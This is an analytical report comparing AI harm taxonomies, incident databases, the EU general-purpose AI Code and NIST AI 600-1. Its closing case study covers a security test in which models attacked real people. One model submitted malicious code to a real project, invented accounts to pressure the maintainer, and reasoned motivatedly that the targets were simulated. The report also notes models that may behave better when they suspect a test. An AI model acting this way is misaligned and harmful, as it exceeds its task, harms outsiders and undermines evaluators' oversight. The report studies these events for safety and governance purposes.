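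- **The meaning of "interacting".** Li and colleagues require the interaction to be intentional. Someone whom a face recognition camera scans in the street would not qualify, but a coder with a looser definition could count her as the person directly interacting with the system.

To separate these explanations, someone would have to code generative and other AI incidents from the same years with one set of definitions.

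### What incident databases leave out

Li and colleagues warn that their incidents probably don't represent the kinds or frequency of harms from generative AI. People readily understand celebrity deepfakes, and newspapers like to report them. Few outsiders hear about a badly cleaned dataset, and employees who secretly use a chatbot at work have reason to keep quiet. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents, also found that AI developers and users report too few incidents.

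Uneven press coverage can greatly distort incident counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that deepfake scams and dangerous medical answers each hurt 1,000 people a year, and that the press reports one in ten scam cases but only one in a hundred medical cases. A database built from press reports would contain 100 scam cases and 10 medical cases, so scams would look ten times as common.

Editors' interests also affect the counts. In a report on incidents from August to October 2025, the AI Incident Database's editors wrote that they had begun to more actively track "epistemic integrity harms," meaning damage to people's ability to tell what is real. A later rise in these cases could partly reflect the closer tracking.

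Some of the recorded harms may never have happened, because the coders assumed the worst case when a report didn't make clear whether anyone was hurt. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have her dog put down. Nobody could say whether this was the wrong decision, but the coders treated it as wrong and recorded significant harm to her. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, counts only harm that reports describe as having occurred or that someone alleges in a lawsuit, complaint or investigation. It might therefore not record a harm in the dog case.

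The links between failures and harms are also only correlations, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A news story may report that a chatbot had weak guardrails and that a user came to harm without establishing that stronger guardrails would have helped. Engineers who investigate a crash can examine the machine, whereas Li and colleagues had only public reports. They suggest using the correlations to decide where a proper engineering analysis is worthwhile.

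Slow harms are nearly absent from the 499 incidents. Loss of a job, addiction and overreliance each appear once. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition includes the word "sudden". The shortage of slow harms could bias the finding about victims, because the ones Li and colleagues have in mind, such as isolation and weaker critical thinking, may fall largely on users.

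A catastrophe that hasn't happened can't appear among the incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes AI incidents as "harm events to individuals and society". None of the 14 failure modes covers a system that pursues aims its makers didn't want, either. Li and colleagues say they chose this scope to study risks that have already caused harm, and they leave existential risk to others.

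The omission matters when people draw general conclusions from incidents. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* sorts cases from the AI Incident Database by cause and concludes that "to date, risk of harm correlates only weakly with model capabilities", because many harms involve simple, single-purpose systems. This describes past incidents fairly and is a good reason not to regulate only the most powerful models. But if the greatest danger from powerful models is a rare disaster, the correlation would look just as weak until the disaster occurred.

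### Developers' warnings compared with incidents

Rao and colleagues approached the same question from the developers' side. In July 2024, they collected about 461,000 model cards, the pages where developers describe their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14 percent had a section on risks, and most of those sections were unedited templates. They used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the rest. They compared these with the 967 risks then in the MIT repository, which they used to represent researchers' concerns, and with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database.

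| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic output (44 percent of mentions, compared with 27 percent of incidents) and technical failures (37 percent of mentions, compared with 24 percent of incidents). Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 percent of incidents. Researchers paid far more attention than the press to socioeconomic and environmental harm, which made up 18 percent of the risks they identified and 4 percent of incidents. Rao and colleagues see this as foresight, because such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news.

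These results fit the finding that malice is prominent in incidents and that testing a model's output doesn't address it. They don't confirm it independently, because the AI Incident Database is also one of Li and colleagues' two sources, so any bias in its reporting affects both studies. Unsurprisingly, developers also say little about criminals on a page meant for people who want to use the model. The relevant warnings they do give may be too vague to help. One card for a video model warns that it "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to fraud, pornography, political deception or no harm at all. Rao and colleagues recommend that every risk description at least specify the situation in which harm could occur.

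### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to 1,331 incidents that involved minors. Of these, 1,143 come from the OECD's monitor, which Li and colleagues had rejected because software compiles it. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor retrieves events from a news service and uses language models to classify them. Jiao and colleagues then coded the cases by hand. They also included incidents involving systems that aren't generative, such as the algorithms that choose videos on TikTok.

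In this collection, "violation of contextual norms" accounts for 398 incidents and malicious use for 228. The first term covers putting a system where it doesn't belong, as when Snapchat gave teenagers a chatbot that discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Li and colleagues have a code with almost the same name, but they list it under development and use it for output that disappoints the user, such as gibberish, so the two codes are not comparable.

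The difference is clearest for sexual images and exploitation, which make up 447 of the incidents. Jiao and colleagues attribute 138 of these to violated norms, 100 to malicious use and 78 to breaches of rules or poor governance. In Li and colleagues' data, malicious use dominates the category that contains sexualization. Children's cases may involve more careless companies and fewer malicious users. The difference may also come from the coding. Jiao and colleagues' data has only one failure code per incident, so a coder who blamed the company that offered an image tool could not also blame the boy who used it.

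Jiao and colleagues measured how well their coders agreed on a random sample of 150 incidents. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, was 0.67 for failure modes and 0.73 for harm categories. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the team treats every finding about failures as provisional. Coders had particular trouble telling improper use from malicious use, and violated norms from breaches of rules. The gap between the two scores is small, but it fits the suspicion that people agree more easily on what happened to a victim than on whose fault it was.

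The study also suggests that incident databases capture some slow harms. Jiao and colleagues recorded addiction or compulsive use 79 times, compared with once in Li and colleagues' data, though they still consider such harms badly undercounted. Slow harms tend to become public when they end in a lawsuit or a death. In one of their cases, a 14-year-old killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. They point out that this could have happened without any single message breaking a safety rule, so a test that checks messages one at a time could have missed the danger.

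Their conclusion that harm to an individual child is frequently linked to harm to the wider population mostly reflects the coding instructions. Coders had to look for one harm of each kind in every incident, and they found a wider harm in 1,329 of the 1,331. The study also did not code whether the child had used the system, so it can't test Li and colleagues' main finding about victims, although some cases plainly fit it. For example, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of girls who had never used it.

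Another case shows how much a single failure code can leave out. In 2025 an AI system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded the failure as poor reliability, but in their discussion they call the system's error ordinary and attribute the severity to the school's procedure, which didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before the police responded.

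## The European code of practice: harms and sources in one regulatory text

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties depend partly on which category a risk falls into. The Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to fulfill these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts chosen by the European Commission, wrote the code's safety and security chapter.

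The European Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025, and has since confirmed that companies can use it to show compliance. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they keep to the Code. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organization GovAI, points out that the Code also influences how the Commission judges companies that have not signed.

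Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting market access and fining providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

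### Four lists in one appendix

The Act defines systemic risk by both source and harm. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale, for example through the many products that companies build on one model. On a strict reading, 100,000 unfair job rejections would not count as a systemic risk if older models would have produced them too.

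Appendix 1 of the chapter divides this material into four lists:

| List | Contents | Entries | Sorts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | Risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole | 5 | Harm |
| Nature of the risk | The Act's own conditions, plus features such as speed and irreversibility | 9 | Mostly how harm unfolds |
| Sources | Model capabilities, propensities, affordances and circumstances | 37 | Source |
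| Specified risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offense; harmful manipulation | 4 | Neither consistently |

The five types all name something people value and can lose, but not all of their examples do. AI can damage privacy or the environment, whereas a "major accident" is an event and hateful content is a kind of output.

Of the 37 sources, 14 are capabilities (what a model can do), such as planning far ahead or evading human oversight. Ten are propensities (what it tends to do), such as inventing facts, discriminating or resisting changes to its goals. The other 13 include access to tools, the number of users and the motives of people who might misuse the model. Nearly all 37 could start a causal chain. One exception is "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". This entry describes a capability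 only by the harm it could cause, so a provider has to know the harm before it can look for the capability.

The code does not list competition between developers as a source of risk, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat it as a major one, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. The omission is understandable because each company applies the list to its own model, and a race isn't a property of any model. But a provider could work through all 37 entries without asking whether it was rushing its tests.

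The list on the nature of risks repeats three conditions from the Act and adds six contributing features. A risk may grow with a model's capabilities or with its reach, materialize quickly, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or let a few people cause disproportionate damage. Lists of harms often omit these features.

### The risks that every provider must assess

The fourth list matters most in practice, because every provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess the risks on it. The last two columns here summarize what the Code's descriptions mention:

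| Specified risk | What the name refers to | Possible causes | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Kinds of weapons and materials | Malicious people; accidents | Not specified |
| Loss of control | An event | Misalignment, deception, self-replication and similar traits of the model | Not specified |
| Cyber offense | An action | Attackers who use the model | Attacks on critical infrastructure |
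| Harmful manipulation | An action | Persuasion, deception or personalized targeting | Damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights |

These headings do not group risks by harm. A biological attack and a cyberattack on a hospital could both kill patients, but the Code lists them as separate risks. The headings also do not group risks consistently by source. The first covers accidents as well as attacks, and loss of control covers any case where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition includes both a terrorist who deliberately releases an unstoppable system and a system that escapes on its own, which Shah and colleagues would separate.

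All four risks are events that come between the source and the harm: an attack, a loss of control or a campaign of manipulation. They are closest to what ISO/IEC calls hazardous events. Defining risks this way probably suits a regulator, because a developer can test before release whether a model helps people plan an attack, but can't count the victims of attacks that haven't happened. A list of capabilities would be too broad, since it would include many that are mostly harmless, such as processing images.

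### Harmful manipulation, step by step

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The call to the grandmother in Philadelphia would not qualify because it targeted one private person. A nationwide wave of such calls might.

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot model, and a political campaign could use it to run thousands of fake accounts that talk with voters one by one. The company has to do roughly the following:

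1. It puts manipulation on its list of risks, whatever it thinks of its own model, and writes scenarios such as the one with the fake accounts.
2. It gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, for example from research papers, incident databases and interviews.
3. It tests the model. It could measure how often the model changes people's minds, and whether it deceives them without instructions to do so.
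4. It works out how the fake accounts could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm.
5. It compares the results with "risk tiers" that it has defined, allows a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
6. Before release, it writes a report for the AI Office that justifies its decision and includes the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. After release, it keeps monitoring the model.

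The list of harms adds very little here, because its main purpose is to help providers find risks, and they have to assess manipulation anyway. Harm becomes relevant again when the company estimates severity, which it may do in figures or in words. To use invented figures, a 1 to 2 percent chance per year of a successful campaign and damage of €50 million to €100 million would give an expected loss of €0.5 million to €2 million a year. But a distorted election has no obvious price, so the company might well prefer to call the probability "unlikely" and the severity "high".

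The list of sources is more useful. Formally, it too serves only to identify risks, but the tests must cover a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", which are largely the terms the list uses. The list can also improve the scenarios. The definition of manipulation doesn't specify whether a person or the model does the distorting, but the listed propensities include a tendency to manipulate or deceive. A company that wrote scenarios only about political campaigns might rely on banning fake accounts, which wouldn't stop a model from manipulating its ordinary users.

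The decision about release also depends mainly on sources. The company must define its tiers by capability, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. For example, a model in the first tier might persuade people about as well as an average leaflet, and one in the second as well as a skilled campaigner. This scale doesn't measure who is persuaded, so a model that was no better than a leaflet with most people but very good at deceiving lonely pensioners could stay in the first tier.

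The company can choose to add other measures to its tiers, such as propensities or risk estimates. Researchers at the JRC, the Commission's research center, propose combining capability thresholds with safety benchmarks because they think an assessment of systemic risk has to go beyond capabilities, though they note that such benchmarks are still developing.

Providers have considerable discretion in how they assess even the compulsory risks. GovAI found that tests for biological risk are hard to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Monitoring after release is also still being developed. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office discussed how data on real-world use could support this monitoring, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

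### What happens to discrimination

Discrimination appears in the appendix as both a harm and a source. The appendix lists "non-discrimination" among its examples of things at risk and "discriminatory bias" among the propensities. But discrimination is not on the short list of specified risks. The closest entry is manipulation, whose description includes exploitation based on protected characteristics.

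A provider therefore has to judge whether discrimination is a systemic risk of its model. It must draw on the example when listing possible risks, and then analyze the nature and sources of each. If it concludes that the discrimination is unrelated to the model's advanced capabilities, it can leave the risk out of the rest of the process.

| Duty | Harmful manipulation | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
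| Consider the risk | Always | Always, as an example to draw on |
| Treat it as systemic | Always | Only if the provider's own analysis finds that it is |
| Write scenarios, test the model, estimate harm | Always | Only if the provider has found it systemic |
| Define measurable capability tiers | Always | Only if found systemic, and the provider may use other criteria if tiers don't suit |
| Report to the AI Office | Process and results | How the provider looked for such risks, and results if it found the risk systemic |

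Suppose a model gives worse references to applicants with foreign names. If the company decides this is a systemic risk, it must follow nearly the same process as for manipulation, and it can't release the model until it considers the risk acceptable. If the company decides the risk isn't systemic, the chapter doesn't require it to test whether the references are fair, even though the applicants lose the same jobs.

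### The dispute over the short list

The code's third draft (March 2025) moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, as Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* reports. CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, objected that the draft had also made it voluntary to address risks from child sexual abuse material and from intimate images made without consent.

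The drafters gave two main reasons. One was that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The other was the Act's definition. Its core, the chairs and vice-chairs say in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and they want the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

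The most detailed reply is CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organization. It goes through the other laws one at a time:

| Law | Why CDT thinks it leaves gaps |
|---|---|
| AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | They apply to finished systems and not to models, and many systems built on a risky model are not high-risk |
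| General Data Protection Regulation | Whether it covers a given model depends on a case-by-case assessment |
| Digital Services Act | Its risk assessments bind only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | It binds only companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and requires no assessment of fundamental rights |

The first row is the most important for discrimination. If a small firm builds hiring software on a large company's model and the model is biased, the firm can redesign its own product but probably can't retrain the model. CDT complains that the draft puts the whole burden on such firms and doesn't even require the large company to tell them how it looked for bias in its data. The small firm's advantage is that it knows its software will rank job applicants and can test it for that purpose. This is a reason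 to give both companies duties rather than exempt the one that trained the model.

The timing widens the gap. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since August 2026, but Uuk notes that the duty to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights applies only from December 2, 2027. According to CDT, that duty covers only public authorities and some private companies.

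However, lawmakers have dealt with some of the other risks elsewhere, as the drafters said they should. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that an amendment to the AI Act bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent. The ban was due to apply from December 2, 2026.

CDT's argument about the definition, that the scale on which people use these models should be enough to make a risk systemic whether or not it comes from new capabilities, is weaker. The Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" and mentions reach in addition. CDT also cites research finding that larger models can be more prejudiced against African American English, even though they understand it better. That fits one of the Code's contributing features, a risk that grows with capabilities,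 but it doesn't quite show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, since smaller ones are prejudiced too.

But the same objection applies to manipulation. People were already using weaker models to write disinformation, and the drafters still put manipulation on the short list of compulsory risks. They could reply that better models make manipulation much more effective, but CDT's evidence suggests that dialect prejudice also grows with capabilities. A strict test of specificity would not by itself explain why only manipulation is on the list.

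CDT also called the draft an outlier because the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counted privacy and environmental damage as systemic risks. That argument is weaker now that the 2026 edition has dropped both subjects.

The final Code is somewhat firmer than the draft, since providers "will draw upon" the examples when they compile their lists. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organization WITNESS called the final Code more balanced but remained concerned that the private sector's interests had come before stronger protection of fundamental rights. The short list may change, since the chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

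### Risks and sources in separate lists

The literature review *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, December 2024) uses a broader reading of the Act's definition. It treats systemic risks as large-scale threats that can affect entire societies or economies, and leaves out the requirement that the risk come from the most advanced capabilities. Under this reading, widespread discrimination could qualify even if old models caused it.

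They started with 1,781 documents, selected 86 papers and derived 13 categories of risk and 50 contributing sources. Keeping the two lists separate avoids the mixture in the Code's short list, where one heading names a kind of weapon and another names an event. It also lets readers ask which sources contribute to which risks. But 13 risks and 50 sources make 650 possible pairs, far more than 86 papers are likely to cover well, so a table of them would have the same problem with empty cells as the MIT repository's table.

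Uuk and colleagues also single out sources of a different kind from the Code's: gaps in knowledge, difficulty in recognizing harm and the unpredictable course of AI development. Most of the Code's 37 sources are things a provider can examine in its own model or in how it releases that model. A regulator can order a company to test whether its model deceives people, but can hardly order it to make AI development predictable. A list that explains society's exposure to AI may therefore be of little use for assigning duties to a company, and the Code's narrower list is better for that purpose.

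### The twelve risks of the NIST profile

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced a longer list with no legal duties attached. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote its *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024 as a companion to NIST's general framework for managing AI risk, which organizations use voluntarily. The profile, also known by its number, *NIST AI 600-1*, lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The grouping here is by what each name refers to:

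| What the name refers to | Risks |
|---|---|
| Something that AI can damage | Data privacy; environmental impacts; information integrity; information security; intellectual property |
| Something that a system puts out | Information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confabulation (another word for hallucination); dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content |
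| A property of the system | Harmful bias and homogenization |
| A setting or a source | Human-AI configuration; value chain and component integration |

This taxonomy is mixed, and some risks fit under several headings. For example, if a chatbot invents a quotation that spreads through the news, that is both confabulation and damage to information integrity.

NIST partly makes up for the mixing with four dimensions for describing a risk: the stage of the system's life, from design to retirement; the scope, which may be one model, an application or a whole ecosystem; the source; and whether harm comes immediately or over a longer time. These dimensions record differences that the twelve names leave out. For example, a model that repeats an address from its training data and a clerk who pastes customers' records into a chatbot both endanger data privacy. The first risk comes from the model,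 so it calls for cleaner training data, while the second comes from the input and calls for rules about what employees may enter.

The source dimension distinguishes the model, its inputs, its outputs and human behavior, but it does not record what the humans intended. A fraudster who clones a voice and a lawyer who fails to check a chatbot's citations would both count as human sources. The MIT repository separates such cases by recording intent.

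Harmful bias has the same rank as weapons in NIST's list. NIST could do this because an organization may ignore any risk in the profile. For each risk on the EU's short list, a provider must run tests, define tiers and justify its decision to a regulator, so including a risk has consequences that it didn't have for NIST.

NIST wrote the profile under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the profile remained in place. According to a later summary of *NIST AI 600-1*, the text was unchanged as of early 2026 and NIST had not announced an extension to AI agents, although an initiative from February 2026 suggested that guidance on them would follow. The EU's Code, published a year after the profile, already lists several sources of risk that matter for agents, such as access to tools, autonomous operation and collusion with other AI systems.

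## From source to harm step by step: pathway models and two real events

A table with harms in the rows and sources in the columns shows where a causal chain starts and ends, but not the steps between. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative tries to fill in those steps for six risks that could end in catastrophe, such as several million deaths. Leading AI companies already test their models for three of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; and sudden loss of control, in which one extremely capable system takes over quickly. The other three are gradual loss of control, in which many smaller disruptions slowly weaken society; environmental damage; and conflict between countries racing to develop AI.

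Chin describes each risk twice, once by its values on seven dimensions and once as a chain of steps.

### Seven dimensions

| Dimension | What it records | How Chin codes the six risks |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to cause harm | Intentional for weapons and cyber offense; variable for sudden loss of control; unintentional for the rest |
| Competency | Whether a system succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted | Variable for environmental damage and conflict; competent for the rest |
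| Entity | Whether humans, AI systems or both act | Humans for weapons; AI for sudden loss of control; variable for the rest |
| Polarity | Whether harm comes from one agent or from several that interact | Multi-agent for gradual loss of control; variable for environmental damage and conflict; single-agent for the rest |
| Linearity | Whether causes lead straight to harm or work through feedback and cascades | Non-linear for gradual loss of control and conflict; linear for the rest |
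| Reach | Whether harm stays with those involved in the activity or spreads to outsiders | Externalized for environmental damage and conflict; internalized for the rest |
| Order | Whether harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect | Second-order for conflict; first-order for the rest |

"Variable" means that a dimension isn't specifically relevant to a risk. Most of the other values have corresponding remedies. For example, intentional harm calls for checks on who the customers are, and harm from several interacting agents calls for a map of their interactions. A remedy for one risk may therefore help with another that has the same value, even if they cause very different harms.

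Two different risks can still have the same values. Chin leaves the entity open for cyber offense because AI agents could in theory attack without human involvement. When a human carries out the attack, all seven values match those of a biological attack. A blackout and an epidemic then have the same profile, because no dimension records what kind of damage people suffer.

Reach comes closest to recording the victims. It separates people who take part in an activity from outsiders, roughly as Li and colleagues did for their 499 incidents. But Chin codes weapons as internalized, even though most victims of an epidemic would have had no part in building or using the model. Chin also codes gradual loss of control inconsistently, with competency and order both variable in the discussion but listed as competent and first-order in the summary.

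### From data centers to climate damage

Chin calls the second method "risk pathway modeling" rather than the more common "threat modeling" because a threat suggests an attacker, and some of these risks don't have one. Each pathway leads from a hazard to an event and then to a consequence. The hazard is usually something a model can do, because the same ability can help a medical researcher or a terrorist.

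The environmental pathway is an exception, since its hazard is a building:

1. Demand for AI grows.
2. Companies run more energy-intensive data centers to meet it. These are the hazard.
3. The data centers use electricity from carbon-intensive sources, so emissions rise.
4. The emissions damage the environment.

Step 3 takes the place of the event. Chin notes that no single event triggers the harm, because it builds up continuously.

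People can intervene between any two of these steps. More efficient training and data centers would reduce the energy needed to meet a given demand, and clean energy would provide that electricity without the emissions. People can still remove carbon from the air after it is emitted.

Where a measure acts in the pathway affects how much it achieves. Suppose a data center uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. It causes 40 million kilograms, or 40,000 tonnes, of emissions a year. Halving its energy use cuts this to 20,000 tonnes, and also halving the grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour cuts it to 10,000. A project that removes 10,000 tonnes from the air would then offset all the remaining emissions, but without the two earlier measures it would offset only a quarter.

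Chin's historical parallel is the damage that chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners did to the ozone layer. Researchers believe this damage led to more skin cancer around the world, including among people who had nothing to do with those appliances. Governments intervened near the start of that causal chain by agreeing in 1987 to phase out the chemicals.

### What a table cell loses

In the MIT repository's table, the data center would probably go in the row for environmental harm and in a column for unintentional causes, either AI or human. Neither label shows that the damage requires both high energy use and a dirty grid. A coder who could record only one cause would have to choose between them, but a pathway can show both, as a fault tree does with an AND gate.

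A cell also leaves out the order of events. In Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control, widely used, capable AI pushes people out of their jobs, and they can then no longer afford what they need to survive. Lost jobs lead to lost autonomy in this pathway, whereas a list of harms would put them side by side as two kinds of damage. A government can therefore still act after the jobs have gone and before the worst harm, by securing people's incomes. Chin expects most measures against this risk to come late in the chain, because few people want to prevent the hazard itself, AI that is good at many tasks.

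Pathways can also branch. In the cyber offense pathway, one capable model makes attacks possible in different areas, and these can damage critical infrastructure, interrupt supply chains or worsen international conflicts. Limiting the model's abilities would reduce all three dangers, but better defenses at a power company would protect the power supply and do little for a port. A table with one row per harm would list these dangers separately, without showing that one measure could reduce them all.

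But pathways are much harder to count, because thousands of incidents can share a cell while hardly any two will share every step. Each of Chin's pathways also follows a single scenario and has no probabilities, so they don't show which measure would save the most lives. Some are rather speculative. The one for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction, and in the one for geopolitical conflict, the triggering event "could be triggered by any event". Chin also admits that the choice of which condition to call the hazard is partly subjective.

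Some of these problems are smaller for an event that has already happened, because investigators can establish many of the steps. Two recent cases are a good test because they are difficult in opposite ways. One is well documented but caused almost no damage, while the other ended in a death whose cause is disputed.

### A security test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what advanced AI models could do for an attacker. In one kind of test, a model has to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of such a test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, a model took action against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 of these actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting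 incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It also invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour.

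Sorting the incident **by harm** leaves little to record. AISI (2026) writes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the episode caused no real-world harm. In its August report, AISI was slightly more cautious, writing that the investigation had not identified any harm, though some of the actions had "a limited real-world effect". Anthropic writes that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". These statements are compatible, since a person can be affected without being harmed in a way that most lists recognize. For example, the maintainer had to examine and reject hostile code while invented people argued for it.

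Shelby and colleagues' definition of harm might include that experience, but it covers only deployed systems, and this was a test. The AIAAIC list's "potential" tag fits this case as poorly as it fits other near misses. The AI Incident Database's "harmed / nearly harmed party" field fits best, because an editor could enter the maintainer and everyone who uses the software. Even then, a ranking by actual damage would put the episode below a scam that costs someone $50. AISI, by contrast, says it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

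**By source.** A coder has too many options here. Neither AISI nor Anthropic wanted this to happen, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call it an accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would class it as a malfunction. Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment if the model had the information it needed to see that its actions could do harm, and a mistake if it didn't.

Mythos 5's written reasoning referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If that had been a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, "mistake" would be a fair label. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by recreating the situation in a simulation without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person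 with no part in the test. They then either asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer or let it continue its task.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When it continued the task, however, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that its arguments for the maintainer being simulated were often invalid. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers also use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably served to complete the task.

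These results are evidence that the attack wasn't just a mistake. Adding information changed the model's answers but not its conduct, so a lack of information can't have been the main problem. But the same study also suggests that the test conditions played some part. When the researchers also added a section instructing the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. AISI had given no such instruction in July, because it wasn't clear that a model with alignment training would need one. An explicit instruction might therefore have prevented the attack, though not reliably.

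AISI itself reports several other conditions. It had deliberately given the models internet access, had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. In some runs, an error in the task description led the model to conclude, wrongly, that it could only succeed by going beyond the task's limits. AISI doesn't think this error fully explains the behavior, because the model did the same in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

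Running different models through the same type of test helps separate the model's contribution from the tester's. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8 percent, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. Differences this large suggest that the conditions alone don't determine what happens. The low figures are harder to interpret, because Anthropic's newer models more often suspected that the challenge was a test of their alignment and may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, since it usually stated in its reasoning that the results it saw were fabricated.

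On this evidence, misalignment is the better main code, with the test conditions as a second cause. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme would similarly put the model under rogue AIs and AISI's choices under organizational risks. AISI says such settings were common practice among testers, but the incident isn't structural by Shah and colleagues' test because AISI could have prevented it alone.

A coder who traces the causes further back could name yet another source. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that favors finishing tasks led to the behavior, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training and call their evidence relatively indirect. Anthropic at first pointed toward the tests, saying the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking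 during testing* (2026). In October the company called the model's behavior severe, Arghire reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

"Accident" better describes four other incidents that Anthropic has disclosed. In those, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, so Claude was relying on false information from the start. At AISI, the connection was intentional, and the model found the evidence about the maintainer on its own.

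**As a pathway.** The steps in the most serious run were roughly these:

1. AISI gives the model a hard task, with internet access on and filters off.
2. The model doesn't find a solution inside the simulated network and looks for one outside it.
3. It treats a real maintainer as part of the exercise.
4. It submits malicious code and presses the maintainer to approve it.
5. The maintainer refuses.

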